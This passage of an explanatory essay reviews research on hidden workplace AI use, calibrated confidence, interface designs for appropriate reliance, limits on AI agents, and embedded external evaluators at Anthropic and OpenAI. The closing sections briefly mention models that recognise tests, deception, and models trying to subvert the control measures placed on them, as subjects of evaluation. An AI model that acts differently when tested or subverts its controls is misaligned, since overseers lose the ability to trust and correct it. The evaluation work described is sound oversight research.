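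The evidence that people tried to get round the ban has held up better. The researchers used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On Google's index of search interest, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day after the ban and 21 points higher on average over the week. The researchers also looked at Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. About 9% more Italians than expected connected through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, while the number using its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

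The researchers had data on searches for VPNs but no daily data on VPN use, so their results show that a ban makes some people look for a way round it, but not how many succeed. People in Italy who looked for a workaround were not necessarily hiding ChatGPT from their managers, who may have been looking for one too. Many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices, so Kreitmeir and Raschky expect that people mostly used them on private devices and home networks. Employers can see much less of what their staff do there.

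### The price of admitting it

People may also hide AI use that nobody has banned if admitting it harms their reputation. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) describe four experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to judge them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them this way.

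*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier summary of the work, reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got help from another source or no help at all. The comparison with other sources of help matters because people may look down on anyone who needs help. In a hiring task where participants' choices affected their own pay, those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

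Other experiments have kept the work identical and changed only what people are told about it. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to assess a piece of code. Those who thought its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments, found that people trust someone who discloses AI use less than someone who says nothing. But those who say nothing risk losing even more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use.

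Hiding AI use at work may be fairly safe. Researchers at the business school HEC Paris asked 130 managers at a large consulting firm to assess briefs by two junior analysts, who had written some of them with ChatGPT's help. The Irish Times' *It pays to use AI on the sly at work* reports that managers suspected ChatGPT in 77% of their assessments when the analysts had used it, and in 73% when they hadn't. That is a *d'* (a measure of how well people tell two things apart) of about 0.13, barely better than guessing.

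The managers rated the briefs written with ChatGPT nearly 10% higher than the others, then lowered their ratings when they learned that analysts had used it. An analyst at this firm would therefore do best to use ChatGPT and not mention it. Truthfully saying they hadn't used it wouldn't help analysts much either, since 44% of managers still thought an analyst had used AI even when the researchers told them that the analyst definitely had not.

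The workplace software company Atlassian ran a similar experiment in spring 2026 with 961 American office workers, who all read the same email summarising a business proposal. Those who saw a note saying that their colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. The company's headline result, that people rated AI users as "10x lazier", is harder to interpret because the starting figure could have been close to zero. When the note said the colleague had used AI to support the team and the client, 51% would recommend them, compared with 43% when it said AI had saved the colleague time. Colleagues who didn't mention AI were still recommended more often than either group.

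Atlassian ran this study and sells software with AI features, so it has an interest in the most hopeful finding, that the laziness penalty almost disappears in workplaces that celebrate AI. Participants described their own team's attitude to AI, and teams that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology firms, so the difference may be due to the kind of people who work there. The 24-point penalty is more credible because Atlassian varied the note and kept the email the same.

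### Whether people hide AI or use it less

Being judged for using AI could lead people to give it up or to hide it. Almog hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would help decide which 30% to invite back at double pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers chosen at random, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

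Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their use of the AI was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. When watched, they took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. In the terms used for the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, being watched made them more reluctant to take advice without improving their discrimination, or how well they chose when to switch.

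This happened even though Almog had told the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another round of the same task, with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork made no difference. They seemed to worry most about looking unsure of their own judgment. Almog later paid some of the workers according to how well another worker did, and asked them to rate candidates for that role. They marked candidates down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for making one extra mistake.

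The workers couldn't conceal their use of the AI, so the experiment can't show how many would have hidden it. It does show that stigma changes behaviour even when everyone has a financial reason to care only about accuracy. It also suggests that an employer who makes workers reveal their AI use will lose some of the benefits of AI unless attitudes also change.

### Distrust of the tool or of the person

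This evidence makes stigma a plausible cause of covert use, but stigma isn't quite the same as distrust of AI. The managers at the consulting firm liked ChatGPT's contribution until they learned it came from ChatGPT. The engineers in the study by Acar and colleagues could see the code and still thought less of its author. In both cases, people judged the worker rather than the quality of the output.

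A manager who has complete confidence in AI might penalise its users even more, reasoning that the machine did all the work. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that she started the research after talking to employees who hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, not because of problems with its output. Convincing a company that AI is reliable would do little to ease these employees' hesitation.

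Fear of losing their jobs can also lead employees to hide their AI use. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Employees with that worry hide their AI use because the AI works well, so their motive is almost the opposite of blanket distrust.

Distrust is one of several reasons people give for hiding their AI use. PagerDuty asked people who had used AI for work why they would hide it. A third said they would do so to avoid scrutiny from managers, 30% because company policy was restrictive, 30% to avoid judgment from colleagues, and 29% because they didn't know whether AI was allowed. Another 29% said they wouldn't hide it at all. These answers are hypothetical, so they are less reliable than records of what people did.

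Some people use unapproved tools because they find them more convenient or more useful. EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* (2026) reports that 21% of the people in Deloitte's survey who used tools they paid for themselves, or that their employer might not have approved, said these tools outperformed the company's own. In an earlier British survey, reported in IT Pro's *Workers are using generative AI tools on the sly*, 40% of respondents thought employees used AI without approval because they saw no risk in it, and 31% thought it was because employees doubted the company could check.

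If employers' distrust were the main cause of unofficial AI use, that use should fall as employers become more welcoming. Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) provides a rough test. The share of employees whose company encouraged generative AI rose from 24% in 2024 to 46%, yet nearly two-thirds still used free tools or paid for their own. Employers may well have known about many of those tools, and some may encourage staff to use AI without paying for it. But encouragement alone evidently doesn't bring all AI use into official channels.

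A better test would ban AI in some randomly chosen departments, permit it in others, and measure how much each group used it without relying on people to report their use honestly. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that bans and stigma cause some covert use, but not to estimate how much.

### How hidden use can do harm

Suppose the director of the skin clinic bans all AI, and a doctor who used to consult the clinic's own chatbot switches to a free one on their phone. The doctor might type in a patient's name and history. In a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished, the lawyer James Longster said that employees who use an unauthorised system are nearly always using a consumer version that will take in the data and train on it. The old chatbot may have kept the same information private under the clinic's contract.

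Leaks are the best-documented danger. Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks how data moves in hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data, Claims Journal reports. Those figures are more convincing than a survey because they don't depend on what people admit. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office staff said they had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31% said they had entered confidential company documents. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from the security company Okta, reports that 16% of employees share login details and passwords with AI tools.

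All three companies sell products that help to control such risks. Their figures measure how often people give AI tools information that could leak, not actual leaks, and some of the figures include approved tools that are permitted to handle such information.

Secrecy can also remove a check. A senior doctor who knows that a chatbot drafted a referral letter can look for the mistakes chatbots tend to make, such as an invented reference or a symptom the patient never had. If the doctor thinks a trusted colleague wrote every word, they may skim it. The HEC Paris experiment suggests that they couldn't tell from the text that a chatbot had drafted it.

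The clinic would also learn nothing from the mistakes. If the chatbot misled the doctor about a drug dose, the clinic would record the error as the doctor's. The director might see no AI errors on record since the ban began and conclude that it was working. Nobody could warn the other doctors who were secretly asking the chatbot the same thing. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg that employers don't necessarily have evidence when staff use a personal ChatGPT account on their phones.

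Each of these steps is plausible, but together they don't prove that hidden AI work contains more errors than open AI work. It might contain fewer. A doctor who can't blame the chatbot has a strong incentive to check its answers, and people make fewer automation errors when they are held accountable for accuracy. The free chatbot might also be better than the one the clinic provided. To find out, researchers would have to compare error rates in hidden and open use, but this is difficult because people who hide their AI use try to avoid being identified.

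A ban backfires only if hidden use is harmful enough to outweigh the drop in the number of users. Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot openly, and after a ban 80 stop and 20 continue in secret. The total harm from AI rises only if each secret user does more than five times as much harm as an open user did. In general, if a share $s$ of users continue, the ban reduces AI-related harm as long as hidden use is less than $1/s$ times as harmful per person.

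For ordinary mistakes, a factor of five seems unlikely. A chatbot gives the same wrong answers whether or not people use it secretly. When they do, nobody else knows to check the answers, but many people didn't get much checking before. Leaks, however, could easily increase more than fivefold if the 100 employees had been using a secure tool that leaked almost nothing and 20 of them moved to consumer tools. A company that bans every AI tool to prevent leaks could therefore cause more of them, while banning only consumer tools and keeping the secure one doesn't have this effect.

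The calculation covers only harm from AI. The 80 employees who obey also lose any good advice the chatbot gave them, and if it was more accurate than they are, the mistakes they make without it may well do more harm than the other 20 employees' secret use.

### Bans that do their job

Many restrictions on AI are sensible even if some people evade them. Israel's block on public chatbots in hospitals, for example, makes it harder for attackers to get into the hospital network even if doctors use chatbots on their phones at home.

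Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data, and it lifted the block after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT during the block did not reduce the pressure on OpenAI to respond, so the number of people who evaded the block is a poor measure of whether it succeeded.

Employers can sometimes catch people who get round a block. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a staff member who had broken its rules on AI use and reached blocked sites through personal accounts, according to Claims Journal. A police force holds information about victims and suspects that it can't allow into a consumer chatbot, however accurate its answers are. But David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations couldn't hope to block every AI tool and that security teams "should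 not assume they are seeing the full picture."

People who distrust AI, or work for someone who does, often just don't use it. In the Henley survey, 63% of workers sometimes chose not to use AI tools even when they had them. Only 39% of the office staff in PagerDuty's survey said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they couldn't. In Atlassian's survey of 1,006 American office workers, nearly 80% said they were entirely open about their AI use with managers and colleagues, despite the penalty found in the company's own experiment. Some may be less open than they say. Others may work with people who know them too well to think them lazy, unlike the strangers in the experiment.

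Enthusiasm for AI can also produce dishonesty. Molly Sands, who runs the research team at Atlassian, says that in the technology industry, people who don't use AI are the ones who have to explain themselves. An employee in that industry might exaggerate how much they use it. Deloitte (2026) reports that 81% of British leaders, managers and workers worry that colleagues use AI to appear more productive than they are.

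The British law firm Shoosmiths offered its 1,500 staff a shared £1 million bonus if together they used Microsoft's Copilot assistant a million times in a year. The HEC Paris researchers praised the scheme because it gives people a reason to report their AI use. Staff could reach the target with four prompts each per working day, and one partner had already used Copilot 800 times in a month, or about 40 times a working day. That partner may have found it extremely useful, but the firm can't tell from a count of prompts which questions were useful and which were asked to help win the bonus.

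## What must a system provide for people to rely on it selectively?

People who use AI, whether openly or in secret, have to decide which of its answers to follow. In most of the experiments so far they decided badly, partly because of how the systems are designed. A chatbot that answers everything in the same confident tone gives users little to judge an answer by except how convincing it sounds. Researchers have tested several ways to give users a better basis for judging, with mixed results.

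### Accuracy on the task at hand

The simplest thing a supplier can tell users is how often the system is right. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether knowing this helps people detect lies. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. For each transcript, they guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could switch to them. The researchers had picked the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and they told some participants how many it got right.

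| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: not told | Switched to the AI's guess: told | Change from first guesses: not told | Change from first guesses: told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy relied on the worst version almost as much as on the best, and the worst version made them less accurate than they had been without it. People who knew its accuracy avoided that loss. Participants typically expected the AI to be right about three times in five, so knowing its accuracy changed their behaviour only when the AI was worse than that.

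The fall in switching is better evidence than the avoided loss of accuracy. With the weakest AI, the two groups ended up about equally accurate, at 26% without the information and 25% with it. The uninformed group's accuracy fell five points because its first guesses had been better than the other group's, probably by luck, since neither group had seen any advice yet. Both the people and this AI were right so rarely that eight fewer switches per 100 transcripts should save only about one right answer.

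Disclosing the AI's accuracy did not reduce underreliance. People who knew that the best AI was right 60% of the time could have scored 60% by copying it, but they scored 46%. Their own first guesses were right about 37% of the time, but they thought they were right around 60% of the time, so the AI seemed no better than they were. Users need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's to compare the two, and even that may not be enough. Zonca and colleagues gave participants both, and the participants still gave their own judgment too much weight.

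The participants also had better information than any real user could get, because the figure described the exact transcripts in front of them. A clinic can only know how a program did on past patients. If the mole program is right 90% of the time overall but 70% of the time on dark skin, the overall figure will mislead a doctor whose next patient has dark skin. The supplier should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of case a user can recognise.

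### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system can also estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the system's accuracy. Suppose the mole program rates 100 moles and gives each rating a confidence of 80%. The program is calibrated if 80 of the ratings are right, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 65 are.

To be useful, a system's confidence has to be calibrated and also has to vary with the difficulty of the case. If a program rates 100 moles with 80% confidence each time and gets 80 right, it is calibrated, but a doctor can't tell from its confidence which 20 ratings are wrong. A second program might report 98% confidence for half of the moles and 62% for the rest. If those figures are accurate, it will also get 80 right, but a doctor who rechecks only the less certain half will find 19 of its 20 mistakes.

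*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on several kinds of questions and had them state their confidence. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admissions test, but most were not confident enough on easy science and reading questions.

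To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers told the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true chances from official life tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by too little. Their average confidence was 34.2% for guesses within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

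The five reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this task than the other six. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score averaged 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better calibrated. But life expectancy is an unusually well-documented subject, and a model that is well calibrated on it may not be on a rare disease.

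Accurate confidence also doesn't help users if they never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared three older models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers. Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which chatbots don't normally display. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. For people who had read the models' explanations, the figure was 59–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

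People did respond sensibly when an answer opened with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". Among the answers where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The participants' own answers did not improve, however. The questions were specialised and most participants knew little about the subjects, so they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps people who know better or can look up the answer, but others may still do best to follow the model.

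### Checks that cost little

Many people who could check a chatbot's answers don't, and often that is reasonable. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, a mistake wastes an hour of the user's time, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. On average, a check then saves 2.4 minutes (5% × 80% × 60). That justifies spending 20 seconds on one relevant sentence, but not five minutes on a long web page. A designer can therefore get people to check more by making checks quicker, without making people more suspicious.

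Designers have often offered explanations instead, hoping readers will notice bad reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

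| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, increasing agreement with the right answers and reducing agreement with the wrong ones. When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people were more likely to agree if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

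Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make the answer seem complete without making it easier to evaluate. An explanation helps when it contains something the reader can test. In the Brazil example, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil has roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

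Sources helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though some of that gap may be due to the sort of person who clicks. The links were also real and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could make wrong answers more credible to people who don't open the links.

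People look at the evidence much more often if it is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents that the system had used were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of that difference was due to having them.

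The results also suggest that explanations can discourage checking. Among people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with about 56% of those who also got a written explanation. The people who got explanations weren't noticeably more likely to accept wrong verdicts, perhaps because these explanations pointed to specific parts of the documents.

Some people don't check a system's answers even when checking is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people consult any website while they answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Both overreliance and underreliance persisted. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, and their existing trust in chatbots affected this more than anything about the particular answer. Participants earned ten pence for each question they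 answered, which gave them little reason to spend time checking. Still, if only habitual sceptics follow a link to a source, it doesn't help the people who most need it. For important facts such as drug doses, a system should show the relevant line of the source beside the answer.

### Known weak spots

Developers often know where a system fails long before they can fix it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling users about these failures helps. Their warnings appeared only on the kinds of cases that the AI usually got wrong and included the AI's accuracy on those cases, unlike a general disclaimer.

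The researchers divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite photographs and identifying birds. Some worked alone, some with an AI system, and some with the same system plus the warnings. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten in its weak spots, such as telling two kinds of woodpecker apart.

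People who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. On satellite photographs, where people were already right about 90% of the time, nothing made a significant difference. But people with the warnings did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without them in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

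The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they copied its mistakes. People who saw the warning avoided this, since they could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they knew they had to.

On the hotel reviews, the warnings didn't significantly improve people's accuracy where the AI was often wrong. One warning told people that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews of a certain type. Since a review is either real or fake, they could have been right about 80% of those reviews by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Apparently few people thought of this or were willing to do it, and most can't spot a fake review unaided. Blanchard and colleagues say the descriptions improved checking and reliance in all three tasks, which is more than these results support.

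A warning about a known weakness should include what to do as well as what to doubt. For example, "Often confuses these two woodpeckers; look at the head" would be more useful than a percentage. Such warnings can't cover failures the developer hasn't found yet.

### Judgment before advice

All of these measures add information to the advice. Another approach is to change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that make people think before they accept an answer. One such feature hides the AI's recommendation until the person has made their own decision.

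Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it, so a company that picks designs by customer satisfaction may well reject the ones that work. Cognitive forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the ones who most need help.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the system's may also make underreliance worse, because people tend to keep an answer they already have. A system that makes doctors answer first could protect them from its mistakes but also lead them to reject many of its corrections to their own.

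Berger and colleagues propose a way round this in which nobody has to evaluate advice. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and that judgment decides it. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ.

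Let $h$ and $a$ again be the accuracy of each person and of the AI, with independent errors. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that one:

$$\text{accuracy} = ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)\,a\,h$$

If doctors are right 80% of the time and the mole program is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and requires a second doctor for 26% of moles. If one doctor instead saw the program's advice and followed it at the rates in the pooled data, accuracy would be 84.5%.

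In practice, errors overlap, so the gain is smaller. Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat AI advice in all ten of their datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews.

The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate when it was right. People given wrong advice that contradicted them usually kept their own answer, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, it would do more harm than advice if being misled by the AI were about three times as bad as missing one of its corrections. Letting the program add biopsies but never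 cancel them would also reduce this danger.

The second person's skill also matters a great deal. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the tree did 17 points better than AI advice if the second person came from the top third, but slightly worse than AI advice if the second person came from the bottom third. A clinic should therefore have trainees judge first and keep the senior dermatologist for disagreements. The tree helps little if nobody is good at the task. On the fake hotel reviews, where people did little better than guessing, AI advice with certain explanations did better than the tree.

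No group has yet used the tree in these experiments. Berger and colleagues calculated the results by pairing judgments that people had already made separately. In a real clinic, a second doctor would know that a colleague and the program had disagreed, and might guess which had said what. The comparison also favours the tree by allowing it up to 50% more human work than giving one person advice, and an organisation might have a better use for those extra hours.

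### Handing over to a person

A system is sometimes most useful when it declines to answer. The chatbot in the film experiments made up details it had no access to. If it had instead indicated that it lacked this information, its users would have been no worse off than people without the chatbot, and more of them might have admitted that they didn't know either.

A system that always declines to answer is useless, so the designer has to set a minimum confidence for answering. Suppose the mole program can rate a mole harmless, recommend a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist. As before, count a needless biopsy as 1 and a missed melanoma as 20. A referral takes time and causes worry, so count it as 0.5, and assume for simplicity that the dermatologist is always right.

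If the program puts the chance of melanoma at $q$, the expected harm of each choice is:

| Choice | Expected harm | Better than a referral when |
|---|---|---|
| Rate it harmless | $20q$ | $q$ is below 2.5% |
| Recommend a biopsy | $1-q$ | $q$ is above 50% |
| Refer the patient | 0.5 | – |

The program should therefore be at least 97.5% sure before it calls a mole harmless, but need only be 50% sure to recommend a biopsy. It should refer any mole that meets neither threshold. A single threshold for both answers, such as "answer whenever you are 90% sure", would call moles harmless despite a 10% chance of melanoma and refer patients who plainly need a biopsy.

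The thresholds depend on who is available to take over. Suppose patients at a rural clinic wait months for a dermatologist, so a referral does as much harm as a needless biopsy. The program should then never refer anyone. It should recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above about 5%, and rate the mole harmless otherwise.

Thresholds also fail if the system's confidence is wrong. If the program puts the chance of melanoma at 2% when it is really 5%, it will call the mole harmless, even though the expected harm of doing so is 1, twice that of a referral. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions, which leads a model to answer some that it should hand over, and underconfidence on easy ones, which leads it to hand over some that it could have answered. In their life-expectancy task, a rule to answer only when at least 90% confident would have made a typical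 model decline questions on which it had a 92% chance of being right. The clinic should set its thresholds using how often the program has been right at each level of confidence, rather than its stated confidence alone.

### Systems that act

All of this assumes that a person can judge the system's answer before it takes effect. An AI agent that sends messages or deletes files may do damage before anyone can check its work, so its users need protection that doesn't depend on spotting the mistake in time.

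The usual protection is to limit an agent's actions according to how much harm they could cause. An agent might read the clinic's calendar freely and move appointments within set hours, but need a person's approval to cancel a patient's surgery. Where possible, the designer can make its actions reversible, so that it drafts a letter instead of sending it, or archives a file instead of deleting it. A log of everything it does lets staff find mistakes and undo them. Asking for approval at every step would recreate the problems of universal checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites evidence that extra steps like these, and letting people choose which tasks to delegate, affect how much they rely on such systems.

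A good record justifies less freedom for actions than for advice. If an agent has completed 1,000 deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300. That rate would be excellent for advice that a doctor reads before acting and tolerable for deleting appointments that a receptionist can restore, but far too high for permanently deleting patient records. A clinic would need many thousands of trials to rule out a dangerous error rate, and a new version of the agent might still behave differently.

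A receptionist can therefore sensibly accept nearly all of a scheduling agent's suggestions about which appointments to cancel, while the clinic makes sure the agent can't cancel 400 appointments overnight.

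## What must institutions do to keep reliance in line with evidence?

Most people who use an AI system can't test it themselves. A doctor at the skin clinic depends on what the supplier, the clinic's managers or a regulator has found out about the mole program, and on whether they share it in a form a busy doctor can use.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if the recipient is trustworthy. People who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, and parents who refused the measles vaccine because they thought it more dangerous than the disease trusted too little. Institutions often describe their task as building trust, but in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the proper aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently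 refused trust".

O'Neill also distinguishes attitudes from judgments. An attitude is a uniform response to a whole type, such as bank managers, and it can persist regardless of the evidence about individuals. A judgment concerns a particular person or claim, and it can be wrong. Blanket distrust of AI is an attitude in this sense. To replace it with a judgment, people need evidence they can assess about the particular system. O'Neill's example of failure is the medical consent form, which meets every requirement but which many patients can't understand. Simplifying evidence can also make it misleading. A school league table is easy to read, but only because it treats a good mark in one subject as equal to a good mark in any other.

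An audit can therefore give an institution a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whether to rely on it. O'Neill thinks many systems of accountability do the second badly, and notes that polls showed trust falling over the decades in which such systems multiplied. The polls are weak support, since she argues in the same lecture that polls of trust provide little evidence of who deserves it. But the distinction is useful for AI because outside evaluation is growing quickly and hardly any of it is aimed at the people who use the answers.

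### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and models can recognise tests. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an evaluator inside AI companies when it published the paper. The argument is still sound, because outsiders cannot inspect a company's safeguards by questioning its chatbot.

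In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to see it and report reasoned conclusions to the public.

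Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

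The business committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would let a second body check METR's reasoning without helping competitors, though the public would then have to rely on the committee as well.

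Readers who can't assess the evidence about Anthropic can at least assess METR. METR is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, but the companies it evaluates have given it access and free use of their models. Its public disagreements with those companies are a better sign of independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

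OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company names four outside assessors, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

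OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

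Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord as including a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its pilot meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the pilot does meet them, each company can decide how much access to give outsiders, since OpenAI's assessors have narrower access than METR's staff have at Anthropic.

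### Testing on the organisation's own cases

If all of these evaluations went well, a hospital would have better reason to believe that a model won't try to get round its safeguards, which is important if the hospital wants to connect an AI agent to its network. But the results wouldn't show how often the model gets a child's antibiotic dose right, or whether it summarises leases correctly for a law firm. The evaluators reasonably focus on dangers that no hospital or law firm could investigate, so buyers have to test the model on their own tasks or find someone who will.

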